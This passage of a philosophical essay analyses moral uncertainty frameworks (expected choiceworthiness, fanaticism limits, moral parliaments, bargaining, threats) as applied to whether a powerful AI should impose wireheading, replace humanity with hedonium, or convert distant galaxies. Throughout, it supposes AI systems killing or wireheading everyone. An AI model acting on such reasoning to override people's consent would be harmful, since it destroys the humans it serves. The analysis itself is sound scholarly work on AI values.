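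They also suggest questioning the scale used to compare Doug's theories. The lie is infinitely bad if the theories agree about the value of a life, which is the natural assumption. But the theories could instead agree about how bad the lie is. Saving ten lives is then hundreds of times more important on the utilitarian theory, so Doug may lie even if he has only a little credence in this way of comparing them.

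A hedonist could use the same move against the ban on forced surgery. Suppose she and the absolutist agree about how bad the surgery is, but she thinks the bliss is a thousand times as good as the surgery is bad. If the absolute ban and hedonism on this scale each get 1% credence, the bliss easily outweighs the surgery. An absolute prohibition therefore protects people from the AI only as long as the common scale favours the prohibition.

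### Can anyone compare the values at all?

Some philosophers think there is no correct scale for comparing stakes across moral theories. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with a world of four people at well-being 50 and another of sixteen people at 25. The larger world is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so it wins if we give the two views equal credence. But if we multiply every value on the average view by a million, the smaller world wins, even though the average view still ranks everything in the same order and with the same relative gaps.

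Hedden argues in *Does MITE Make Right?* that no choice of multiplier is principled. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. With the obvious numbers, someone should support it unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view. A larger multiplier for the average view changes how much the population must grow before the total view outweighs it, but nothing in either theory indicates where that point should be. By the same argument, nothing in hedonism or pluralism determines whether S is 6 or 7, although the fate of the Milky Way may depend on it.

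Hedden considers several ways to fix the scale. Ted Lockhart proposed that every theory has the same amount at stake in every situation, which is range normalisation over the available options. Hedden replies that a theory would probably need a different scale in each new situation. Andrew Sepielli suggested that if two theories assign the same blame for an act, the act is equally wrong according to both. But a theory that denies free will might assign no blame for any act and still count some acts as terrible.

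Hedonism and pluralism both regard an ordinary headache as bad for the person who has it. If we assume that they also agree on how bad it is, we can interpret S as comparing the value per unit of resources of the best hedonium, according to hedonists, with that of the best civilisation, according to pluralists. Nobody knows either value, but finding them is now partly an engineering problem. On this assumption, a pluralist who simply adds pleasure to other goods would also have to value hedonium's pleasure as much as a hedonist does. She would prefer civilisations only if their friendships and discoveries made up for the lost pleasure.

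MacAskill and colleagues defend a scale that is independent of any particular theory. On such a scale, two versions of hedonism could agree on every ranking and differ only in how important they make everything. A person unsure which version is true would have to use her average estimate of S. If she is 99% sure that S is 1, but gives a 1% chance to a version of hedonism on which it is 1,000, her average is about 11 and the weighing favors hedonium. She can avoid this result by giving the inflated version far less credence, or by giving some credence to equally inflated versions of pluralism.

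Hedden goes further and tentatively suggests that what people ought to do may not depend, in any important sense, on their moral uncertainty. If so, there would be no need for a common scale, but people who are unsure whether hedonism is true would still have to decide what an AI may do.

### Fanaticism in AI decision procedures

Computer scientists have tried to limit fanaticism in machines that weigh several moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two burning rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is a 50% chance that they are out. Under a utilitarian theory, which has 99% credence, entering the left room scores −1 and entering the right room scores −2. Under a theory of duty, which has 1%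 credence, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. The expected score is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room, as the theory with 1% credence recommends.

They define a decision method as fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and options it starts with, someone could add theories with a combined credence of at most k that take over the ranking. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. They propose replacing the average with something less sensitive to extreme values, such as a trimmed average, which discards the highest and lowest scores up to a chosen share of credence, or the weighted median, which is the middle score when theories are weighted by credence. They prove that trimming prevents takeovers by theories with less than the chosen share, and that the median prevents them entirely.

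At 13% credence in hedonism, the median ranks hedonium below flourishing however large S is. A trimmed average with a 15% cutoff gives the same result, but a 10% cutoff keeps hedonism in the average, so S matters again. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median also ignores the stakes when one theory has more than half the credence. That theory then decides everything, so a person who was 51% sure of hedonism would have to impose electrodes on everyone, just as she would under My Favourite Option.

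*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) instead adjusts credences to the situation. In its version of the example, a hospital is burning in a country under blockade, and the robot can save either a patient or a store of insulin. Saving the insulin is better only if the blockade lasts, which a small robot can't predict reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by a reliability factor of 0.1 for the insulin room, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. Each option gets its own set of credences. A more cautious alternative uses the smaller of the original credence and the reliability factor before rescaling.

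The same adjustment would make hedonium much harder to justify, since an AI may be unable to tell whether hedonium feels anything. If we multiply hedonism's 13% credence by 0.1 for questions about hedonium, it falls to about 1.5%, and S has to exceed 59 instead of 6.7. But this doubt is about the facts, and a hedonist who maximises expected pleasure has already allowed for it, so lowering the credence in hedonism as well may count it twice.

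Szabo and Modgil tested the method with proofs and worked examples rather than experiments, and left its effect on fanaticism for later work. They proved that with either adjustment, maximising expected choiceworthiness can select an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative. In their example, two forms of utilitarianism rank the left room above the right, one scoring them 1 and 0 and the other 4 and 3. After the adjustment, the left room has an expected score of 2.2 and the right room about 2.6, so the robot chooses the right room.

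Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the reversal isn't necessarily a fault in their method. But people usually take the Berkeley case to show that the overall figure was misleading, which is a reason not to act on it.

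The reversal is a serious problem for anyone who wants a shared prohibition. Suppose one theory scores dolorium −10 and flourishing 10, while a second scores them −100 and −20. Flourishing scores much higher than dolorium on both theories. But if the context gives the first theory 95% of the credence when evaluating dolorium, and the second theory 95% when evaluating flourishing, dolorium scores −14.5 and flourishing −18.5. Dolorium then has the higher score, so the AI would fill the galaxy with pain.

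## What moral parliaments and bargaining would decide

When hedonists and their rivals both value resources linearly, maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the hedonists either every galaxy or none. People who disagree usually bargain instead, with each side giving way on what it cares about less. Some philosophers think a morally uncertain person should do something similar, by working out what representatives of the theories she takes seriously would agree to. Hedonists and their rivals have plenty to bargain over, because hedonists lack the special attachment to the Milky Way that most other people have.

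### A parliament that believes in a lottery

Bostrom proposed this "parliamentary model" in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, set it out in more detail. For someone with 13% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism, it works like this:

1. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to her credence in it, so the hedonists get 13 seats out of 100.
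2. The delegates negotiate. They can swap votes on one issue for votes on another, or propose a compromise that nobody had listed.
3. Each delegate votes for one option, believing that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
4. The parliament then adopts whichever option has the most votes.

The false belief in step 3 is deliberate. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, 51 of them could ignore the other 49. In a lottery, every vote shifts the odds, so even a large majority has a reason to seek a small minority's support.

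Suppose the vote is about the whole reachable universe. The 87 rivals agree on an ideal future, which is worth 1 to them, and give 0 to a future in which hedonium replaces everybody. Without a deal, they believe they face a 13% chance of replacement, so the vote is worth 0.87 to them. Someone then proposes sparing the Milky Way and turning every other galaxy into hedonium. If a flourishing Milky Way is worth 0.9 to the rivals, they should accept, since 0.9 for certain beats 0.87. The hedonists should accept too, because they can then expect almost all the possible pleasure instead of 13% of it. If the Milky Way were worth only 0.8 to the rivals, they would refuse this deal but could still offer the hedonists up to 65% of the other galaxies.

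In Bostrom's example, a person gives 90% credence to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates decide most issues, but the utilitarian delegates give up their influence on those issues to win the one they care about most. The person might then donate part of her income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one on which pigs matter too but clams don't, 10% in one on which all animals matter, and 20% in a ban on pork. The first view favours the pie. My Favourite Theory picks the pie and My Favourite Option picks the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because although hardly any delegates would rank it first, none would strongly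 object to it, while 60 would strongly object to the pie.

Actually holding the lottery would be much more dangerous. If the hedonists and their rivals failed to agree, there would be about a one in eight chance that an AI would turn everybody into hedonium. Any group that refused to compromise would also keep its chance of winning, so strict negative utilitarians with two seats would have a 2% chance of painlessly ending all life. Newberry and Ord let the option with the most votes win because a lottery could select one that almost everyone opposes.

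But if the hedonists' rivals split into ten delegations that each insist on a different ideal civilisation, the hedonists win the vote, as they did under My Favourite Option. The ten delegations have good reason to join forces, but the model doesn't describe how negotiations go, so we can't be sure they would unite. Newberry and Ord accept that the parliament is a family of proposals, and that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

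### Turning the bargain into a formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For hedonists with 13% credence and rivals with 87%, it selects the option that maximises

(hedonists' gain)^0.13 × (rivals' gain)^0.87.

Each side's gain is its improvement over the disagreement point, the outcome if the two sides fail to agree. Because the formula multiplies the gains, an option that gives either side almost no gain scores badly. The exponents give more weight to the more probable side's gain.

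The formula works without a common scale for the two theories. If the hedonists multiply all their values by a million, every option's score rises by the same factor and the choice stays the same. The choice therefore doesn't depend on S, the ratio of stakes that determined it under expected choiceworthiness. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the choice either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

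How strongly the formula favours compromises depends on credence. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each side's favourite option is worth 1 to that side and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. The formula selects the compromise whenever each side has at least 30% of the credence. With only 13%, the hedonists would get a 43% chance of the compromise, and the rivals would otherwise get their favourite.

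The disagreement point is harder to justify. When two people negotiate, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they don't reach a deal, but moral theories have no obvious equivalent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including the worst result for each theory, a lottery that picks which theory to follow with chances equal to the person's credence in each, and doing nothing.

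Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose another approach, based on property. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to that person's credence in the theory, and can spend or trade it. They drop the exponents from the formula, since credence already determines what each side owns. In their first case, Jane is torn between giving her fortune to a deworming programme and to local soup kitchens. Neither representative has anything to offer the other, so Jane should split the money in proportion to her credences. If the two representatives would otherwise cancel out each other's work, for example by funding fertility treatment and contraception, they should both give to a third charity that each thinks fairly good.

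### Dividing the galaxies

Suppose an AI can use 20 billion galaxies, and that both sides get zero value if they don't agree. If both value resources linearly and each sees no value in the other's galaxies, the formula selects the hedonium share h that maximises

h^0.13 × (1 − h)^0.87.

The answer is h = 0.13, so the hedonists get 2.6 billion galaxies and their rivals the other 17.4 billion.

Suppose 1% of the galaxies is enough to satisfy the rivals completely. Giving them more wouldn't help them, and giving them less would hurt them a lot, so they get 1% and the hedonists get 99%. The hedonists do well despite the low credence in hedonism because their rivals want so little.

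This result depends on all the rivals being easy to satisfy. If rivals with 67% of the credence are satisfied with 1% of the galaxies, but rivals with another 20% are linear, then hedonism, with the last 13%, shares the remaining 99% of the galaxies with the linear rivals in the ratio 13 to 20. Hedonium then gets about 39% of the galaxies.

In the linear case, the formula is also indifferent between turning 13% of galaxies into hedonium for certain and taking a 13% chance of turning them all into hedonium, because both options have the same expected value for each side. This is disturbing because the Milky Way is one of the galaxies, so the lottery carries a 13% chance that everyone dies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same objection using the example of a philanthropist who feels drawn to splitting a budget between poverty and animal welfare. They think such people would not generally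 be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give the whole budget to one cause. Their working paper tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The later published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, concludes only that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

### If the rivals think hedonium is bad

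So far the rivals have regarded hedonium as a waste of space. Some might consider it bad in itself, perhaps because they find it degrading. Let b be how bad they think a galaxy of hedonium is, as a multiple of how good they think a flourishing galaxy is. If both sides still get zero without a deal, and both are linear, the hedonium share becomes

h = 0.13 ÷ (1 + b).

| How bad hedonium is to the rivals (b) | Hedonium's share | Galaxies, out of 20 billion |
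|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | 13% | 2.6 billion |
| 1 (as bad as flourishing is good) | 6.5% | 1.3 billion |
| 9 | 1.3% | 260 million |
| 99 | 0.13% | 26 million |

The hedonists' share shrinks but doesn't disappear, because the rivals will put up with a little hedonium to get everything else. The bargain fails if the rivals already have what they want and think hedonium even slightly bad. Suppose that without a deal humanity keeps the Milky Way and the other galaxies stay empty, and that this fully satisfies the rivals. They then gain nothing from a deal, so they have no reason to accept one, and nobody makes any hedonium. If they were indifferent to hedonium, they would have no reason to refuse. A bargain is also impossible if the rivals regard the smallest amount of hedonium as infinitely bad.

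Under Kaczmarek and colleagues' disagreement point, the rivals' dislike makes no difference. The hedonists own 13% of the galaxies and will make hedonium there unless somebody offers them something they like better. Offering them flourishing civilisations won't work, because by assumption they don't value those, so hedonium gets 13% whether b is 0 or 99. How much an AI should care about this objection therefore depends on who owns the galaxies to begin with, and the discussion of rights theories showed that there is no agreed answer.

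### The Milky Way for people, the rest for pleasure

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that would kill everyone to maximise pleasure. He proposes a compromise in which it spares the Milky Way and converts the other galaxies. He is reluctant to accept the sacrifice of humanity for a greater good, and finds it even less appealing because the AI could achieve nearly the same fraction of the possible good with much less harm to us.

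The bargaining formula shows when the rivals should agree to the compromise. Let m be the share of their ideal future that a flourishing Milky Way achieves by itself, and suppose the other galaxies contribute the rest evenly. If both sides get zero without a deal and the rivals think hedonium merely worthless, the hedonists get

0.13 ÷ (1 − m)

of the other galaxies, up to all of them. At m = 0.5 they get 26%, and once m reaches 0.87 they get everything outside the Milky Way. The compromise therefore suits people who would be nearly content with one excellent galaxy. Someone who is linear about friendship and discovery would be giving up almost everything she values, and should hold out for most of the galaxies.

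Bostrom's compromise is an example of moral trade, which Ord's *Moral Trade* defines as an exchange after which people with different moral views both think the world is better or their obligations better met. Forethought's 2025 analysis by Moorhouse and MacAskill compares such a trade to a multimillionaire buying Roman coins with portraits of Julius Caesar. He wants every one, and he can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth because nobody else wants them as much. Similarly, if most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a small group of total utilitarians wants to use the other galaxies, both groups can get nearly everything they hope for.

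Trade also protects people when the hedonists own a share of every galaxy. A hedonist who owned 13% of the Milky Way would be better off swapping it for slightly more matter elsewhere, and her rivals would gladly make that trade.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about trade between views that are all linear and don't discount the future. These views can still gain from a "hybrid good", such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose hybrid societies achieved 90% of the best possible result on each view. If the hedonists started with 13% of the property and their rivals with 87%, Kaczmarek and colleagues' formula would give about 72% of the galaxies to hybrid societies and the rest to the rivals' ideal civilisations. The hedonists would then get 65% of the value they could hope for instead of 13%, and the rivals about 93% instead of 87%. But if hybrid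 societies achieved only half of the best result on each view, neither side would gain by creating them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect each linear view's best use of resources to be so specific that few good hybrids exist.

People with similar views may have especially little to trade. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods can't build one temple that satisfies both, while either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist. Similarly, two hedonists who disagree about which minds feel the most pleasure want to use the same matter in incompatible ways, and each might gain more from a deal with someone who only wants to preserve beautiful planets.

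Hedonists could also have fewer rivals who are easy to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that as people become enormously rich, they will spend more on whatever they can never get enough of, perhaps art on a galactic scale or shrines to themselves. Hedonists would then have to compete with them for distant galaxies.

A prohibition could also prevent these trades. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, the majority may ban something it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. The near-unanimous rule has the same fault, since it can ban hedonium even in galaxies that only hedonists want.

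### What the delegates would settle for

If the delegates can trade across all four cases, the rivals will probably use their influence to stop imposed wireheading and replacement, which most of them regard as grave wrongs. The hedonists will concede these two cases, because the people in the Milky Way add very little to total pleasure compared with the other galaxies.

| Case | Delegates trade across all the cases | Decided alone, most votes win | Decided alone, by a real lottery |
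|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary wireheading | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Imposed wireheading | Excluded | Excluded, if the rivals vote together | 13% chance |
| Replacement | Excluded | Excluded, if the rivals vote together | 13% chance |
| Unclaimed resources | Some hedonium, possibly nearly everywhere | None, if the rivals agree on another use | 13% chance of hedonium everywhere |

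If the rivals had no distant galaxies to offer, they could instead propose free clinics that give an implant to anyone who asks. Ignoring the pleasure in ordinary lives, hedonists who believed they had a 13% chance of imposing implants on everybody should accept if they expected more than about 13% of people to ask for one. This deal respects consent and requires the rivals to give up little.

Dividing people up in proportion would be a terrible compromise. Thirteen per cent of humanity is about a billion people, and fitting only them with electrodes would hardly satisfy a rights theorist. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the same point about a trolley that will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man called George in front of it. Dangling only George's legs over the track would save one stranger and still violate George's rights. For someone with 10% credence in pushing George and 90%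 in leaving him alone, they offer two ways to decide. One is a lottery, which one author finds plausible and another wildly unattractive. The other is to choose the option most likely to win that lottery, which here means leaving George alone. If an AI had to choose between wireheading everyone and wireheading nobody, and no deal were possible, this second method would also leave people alone.

The woman in the voluntary case could use the method for herself, because her time is divisible. Suppose she gives 13% credence to hedonism about well-being, expects to live another twenty years, and considers only her own good. A proportional split would give her about two years and seven months of bliss and leave the rest for friends and books. She might do better by trading between the theories. If her objective-list view gives most weight to the years when her mind is sharpest, she could assign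 hedonism the last few years instead, with a little extra time in return.

### One big decision or several small ones

Hedonists and their rivals can trade one issue for another only if they decide both together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and can give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The utilitarian cares far more about extinction, and the common-sense moralist cares far more about not killing. If Jenny treats this as one decision, the formula's solution is to let the two die and fund extinction-risk reduction, which gives each side what it values most. If she treats it as two decisions, the solution is to toss a coin for each.

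An AI could face the same pair of problems: what to do with people and what to do with empty galaxies. Suppose hedonism's rivals get 0.9 of their value from the first issue and 0.1 from the second. Separate lotteries would give them an expected 0.87 and leave a 13% chance that the AI wireheads or replaces everyone. Both sides prefer a joint deal that spares people and gives the distant galaxies to hedonium, because it is worth 0.9 to the rivals and almost full value to the hedonists.

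Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right set of options is whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can settle both of her questions at once, though nobody can settle the rest of her life in one afternoon. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) describes how bargains could also stretch over time. Suppose one part of a person thinks eating meat is seriously wrong and the larger part doesn't mind either way. A plate with 40% salad and 60% meat would please neither part much, but she can order the salad today and do more charity work later in return.

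A powerful AI could presumably plan much further ahead than Jenny, so on this reply it should bargain over much larger bundles. Larger bundles would protect people from wireheading because they contain more things to offer the hedonists. But Newberry and Ord warn that a single decision about everything would be too complex to give practical guidance.

Small decisions can also go round in circles. Suppose hedonists have 13% of the seats, pluralists 47% and people who mainly want to prevent suffering 40%. They are deciding what to do with the distant galaxies:

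| Delegates | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonists (13%) | Hedonium | Civilisations | Empty |
| Pluralists (47%) | Civilisations | Empty | Hedonium |
| Suffering-focused (40%) | Empty | Hedonium | Civilisations |

If the delegates vote on two options at a time and make no deals, hedonium beats civilisations by 53 to 47, civilisations beat empty galaxies by 60 to 40, and empty galaxies beat hedonium by 87 to 13. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore pick the winner. If the parliament first votes between civilisations and empty galaxies, and then between the winner and hedonium, the AI makes hedonium in every distant galaxy, although 87% of the delegates would rather leave those galaxies empty.

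Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major theoretical defect, and they don't think a better voting rule would remove them without serious drawbacks. They cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless or too timid about tiny chances of enormous value, or else inconsistent in this way across choices. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the cycles by accepting fanaticism. In this example, the delegates could also avoid the cycle by negotiating a division of the galaxies before anyone calls a vote.

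### Threats

A bargain depends on what happens without one, so a negotiator can gain by making that outcome worse for the other side. Suppose the hedonists can credibly threaten something that costs them nothing, but that their rivals think is D times as bad as their ideal future is good. If both sides are linear, hedonium's share rises from 13% to

0.13 × (1 + D),

up to 100%. At D = 1 the hedonists get 26%. Once D is about 6.7 they get everything, including the Milky Way and the people in it. This is the main way in which the bargaining formula can still be fanatical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that an improbable theory can win outright if the disagreement point is far worse for its rivals than for itself.

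Even if nobody makes a threat, the rivals may be desperate to agree if the disagreement point is the worst outcome available and the AI could make dolorium. With the last section's figures for dolorium, the formula gives the hedonists every galaxy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that both sides think is worse than some other available option. That removes dolorium and returns hedonium's share to 13%.

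The remedy works for an imaginary negotiation because the person imagining it can rule out threats, but real groups bargaining over galaxies can't. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. They also suspect that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. A rights theorist who refuses to threaten innocent beings would be at this disadvantage against a hedonist who asks only whether the threat will increase total pleasure.

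### Building the parliament into a machine

Some researchers want an AI to run a moral parliament and follow its decisions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a version in which the AI simulates delegates who deliberate, negotiate and vote. It suggests that the utilitarian delegates might want to replace humanity and that the Kantian delegates would adamantly oppose this. It concludes that such a parliament would not guarantee that AIs benefit us.

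The pretend lottery would be harder to run with simulated delegates. Newberry and Ord admit that real members of parliament would eventually notice that the option with the most votes always wins, so they stipulate that their imaginary delegates don't know this. If each delegate is a capable AI system, it might work out the rule for itself. The rivals would then realise that their 87 votes are enough to win, and would have no reason to offer the hedonists any galaxies. A designer could keep the compromises by using a real lottery, but would have to accept some chance that the hedonists win it.

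*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training machines, also arrives at voting. It proposes a principle of "Proportional Say", on which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. But the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting system has all the properties people would like. Designers usually give up either the guarantee that the system never picks an option when everyone prefers another, or the guarantee that the choice between two options doesn't depend on a third. Choosing at random to avoid this tradeoff also has significant problems, according to the paper.

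*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports a small trial of a system that combines models of several ethical theories by maximising expected choiceworthiness, without bargaining. The system matched common-sense moral judgements better than a model of any single theory and did about as well as Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgement. But the part in which PhD students rated the results used at most 16 pairs of sentences and no complex dilemmas, so we can infer little from it about how a machine would choose between people and hedonium.

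An AI would also need to know how many seats to give each theory. Szabo and Modgil suggest that it could learn a person's credences through dialogue and update them as her values change. This would suit a parliament that makes one decision at a time, but it could undermine deals that take a long time to carry out. Suppose the hedonists agree to spare the Milky Way in return for distant galaxies that the AI will reach in a thousand years. If the person's credence in hedonism falls from 13% to 4% next week, the AI has to decide whether the hedonists still get the distant galaxies.

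Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers real agreements of this kind, made before anyone knows which moral view is right. Two people could agree that one will pay the other if extensive reflection by a trusted AI vindicates a hedonic conception of well-being, and that the payment will go the other way if it doesn't. A hedonist who cares about owning galaxies only if hedonism is true might give up her claim to them if it is false. Her rivals could make the opposite promise, and both sides would expect to do better than with a fixed split. They would have to sign before the AI gives its answer, because afterwards the winner would have no reason to. The essay also warns that early agreements may be rash. Anyone who signed this one without exempting the Milky Way would be risking everyone's life on the AI's answer.

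## Why a convinced hedonist might still not impose it

A hedonist can have reasons to leave people alone even when nobody offers her a deal. If those reasons are good, she could support a ban on imposed wireheading and replacement and still believe that only pleasure matters. Her credence in hedonism would then no longer count against the ban.

The forum essay *Why I hope certain hedonic utilitarians don't control the long-term future* argues that a future with the most pleasure might contain nothing like a happy life. A self-described hedonistic utilitarian replied that they would think for a long time before turning the universe into hedonium. They also wouldn't force a future on people who would reject it, even if they were completely certain of their theory. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who is more drawn to objective-list theories, also replied to the essay, saying that actual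 hedonists in the effective altruism movement take moral uncertainty seriously. Chappell is therefore optimistic that they would not replace rich, happy lives with a bland universe of hedonium, whatever their theory implies.

That prediction about people doesn't fit everyone. Another forum participant, who fully endorses maximising expected pleasure, wrote that they would recommend killing everyone if the theory implied it. They don't think it does at present, partly because villains tend to go to prison, where they can't do useful work or donate. A hedonist who is sure of her theory also has no moral uncertainty to restrain her, so she needs other reasons to hold back.

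### What a delay would cost

One such reason is that she might make a mistake she can't undo:

1. A hedonist may be wrong about what is valuable, about which physical systems feel anything, or about which experience is best.
2. Wireheading or replacing everyone would end the inquiry that could correct the mistake.
3. Waiting would give someone a fair chance of finding the mistake first.
4. Waiting costs little compared with the value of getting the answer right.

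Premise 4 looks false at first. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives we lose by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once. A century's delay would therefore lose about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives a second. For a hedonist, the expected loss could be even greater, since hedonium should produce pleasure more efficiently than simulated people do.

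But these huge numbers are tiny fractions of what remains. Galaxies last for billions of years, and Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The expansion of the universe adds little urgency. Each year it puts about three of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies permanently out of reach, so waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them.

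Bostrom was mainly concerned with the risk that humanity never settles space. For a hedonist, filling the galaxies with hedonium that feels nothing would waste them as much as never settling them, so she has the same reason to put safety before speed.

### Acting now or after a thousand years

Suppose a hedonist is certain that only pleasure matters and has two designs for hedonium, exactly one of which feels anything. She thinks design A is 60% likely to be the one that does. A universe of working hedonium is worth 1 to her, a universe of the other design is worth 0, and the pleasure in ordinary human life is negligible by comparison. If she acts now, she chooses A, which has an expected value of 0.6.

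If she waits a thousand years, research has a probability r of identifying the right design. If it fails, she chooses A anyway. There is also a probability q that she loses her chance to act, perhaps because of a disaster or because somebody else takes control. Assume that the pleasure would be spread evenly over a billion years, so that the delay itself costs only a millionth of the total. Ignoring that millionth, waiting is worth

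(1 − q) × (r + (1 − r) × 0.6).

| Chance that research succeeds (r) | Value of waiting if she cannot lose her chance | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | about 6% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.96 | about 38% |

If she couldn't lose her chance, then even at r = 10% she could wait about 50 million years before waiting became worse than acting at once, after accounting for the galaxies that would move out of reach. The risk of losing her chance therefore matters far more than the length of the delay.

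Her uncertainty in this example is about the facts. MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to moral questions. They imagine a foundation head with $10 million to spend on either malaria prevention or better conditions for hens. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no value, but if they do, the hen campaign would achieve 38 times as much as the malaria grant. On these figures, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million, on top of the $10 million, to learn the answer before making the grant.

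Similarly, suppose a woman has 95% credence in hedonism and 5% in pluralism, and thinks that the stakes are equal and that the other's ideal future has no value on either theory. Learning which theory is true would raise the share of the possible value she can expect from 95% to 100%. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 5% of the possible value to find out, which is 50 million years' worth on the assumptions above.

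But information is worth having in this sense only if it might change what someone does. A hedonist who is certain that hedonism is true would have no such reason to fund moral philosophy, though she should still fund research into consciousness.

Premise 2 is also weaker for her than for most people. An AI could wirehead everyone, continue the research alone and switch the implants off if it found a mistake. It could not bring back people it had killed, but a hedonistic utilitarian thinks new minds with the same amount of pleasure would make up for them. For her, the irreversible losses are wasted resources and the end of research. Humans are useful to that research because they can report what they feel, but this is a reason to leave only some of them without implants, perhaps just a few thousand.

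### Who would decide later?

Waiting helps only if whoever decides later is willing and able to use what they learn. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this objection to people who want to prevent extinction so that later generations can decide whether civilisation should continue. In the worst futures, nobody is likely to have both the power and the motivation to stop. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than we would now. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's warning that if people settle space before they finish reflecting, they may end up too far apart to coordinate. One commenter adds that it wouldn't be reassuring if a machine bent on turning the universe into paperclips paused to consider what colour to make them.

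A hedonist also worries that later decision-makers might reflect carefully and still reject hedonium. Few philosophers are hedonists now, and *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that events this century might fix values, institutions and shares of resources indefinitely. If she thinks her rivals have a 40% chance of securing a permanent ban, q is too high in every row of the table, and she should act while she can. If she is certain of hedonism, she would see her rivals' careful verdict only as a lost opportunity, whereas an uncertain hedonist might take it as evidence that she was wrong.

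The argument from irreversibility also has less force for a hedonist who cares only about people who already exist. Everyone who dies while she waits loses whatever bliss an implant would have given them, and if she waited a thousand years, everyone now alive would die without it. Bostrom makes a similar point about space settlement. On a person-affecting view, the risk of catastrophe has to be weighed against the risk that people die of old age before they can benefit, which is a reason to hurry. That reason would mostly disappear if an AI could stop people ageing, because they could then wait in good health. Until then, irreversibility does least to deter the hedonists who have the most direct reason to want wireheading imposed.

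### Restraint as a way to get along

Hedonists may also hold back because other people would fight them. This reason applies only if keeping the peace would lose less pleasure than fighting, and if other people would believe the hedonists' promises. In a forum discussion about killing everyone to make room for happier beings, one participant argued that utilitarians should commit in advance never to do this, because they gain more from cooperation than from conflict. The participant, who does not identify as a utilitarian, also thought it would be absurdly single-minded to refuse existing beings even one galaxy out of billions.

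The arithmetic supports this for hedonium. A hedonistic utilitarian gains about one part in 20 billion by converting the Milky Way as well as everything else. If the attempt carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of a war in which she lost all the other galaxies, the expected loss would be 20 times the gain. The case for restraint is weaker for a hedonist who wants bliss for existing people, because leaving them alone means giving up everything she wanted.

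A critic in the same discussion raised the case of a dictator who controls the Earth so completely that they have nothing to fear from other people and need nothing others could offer. Even if promising restraint was wise earlier, breaking the promise may now yield more pleasure, and it isn't clear that every such dictator could have bound themselves to it beforehand.

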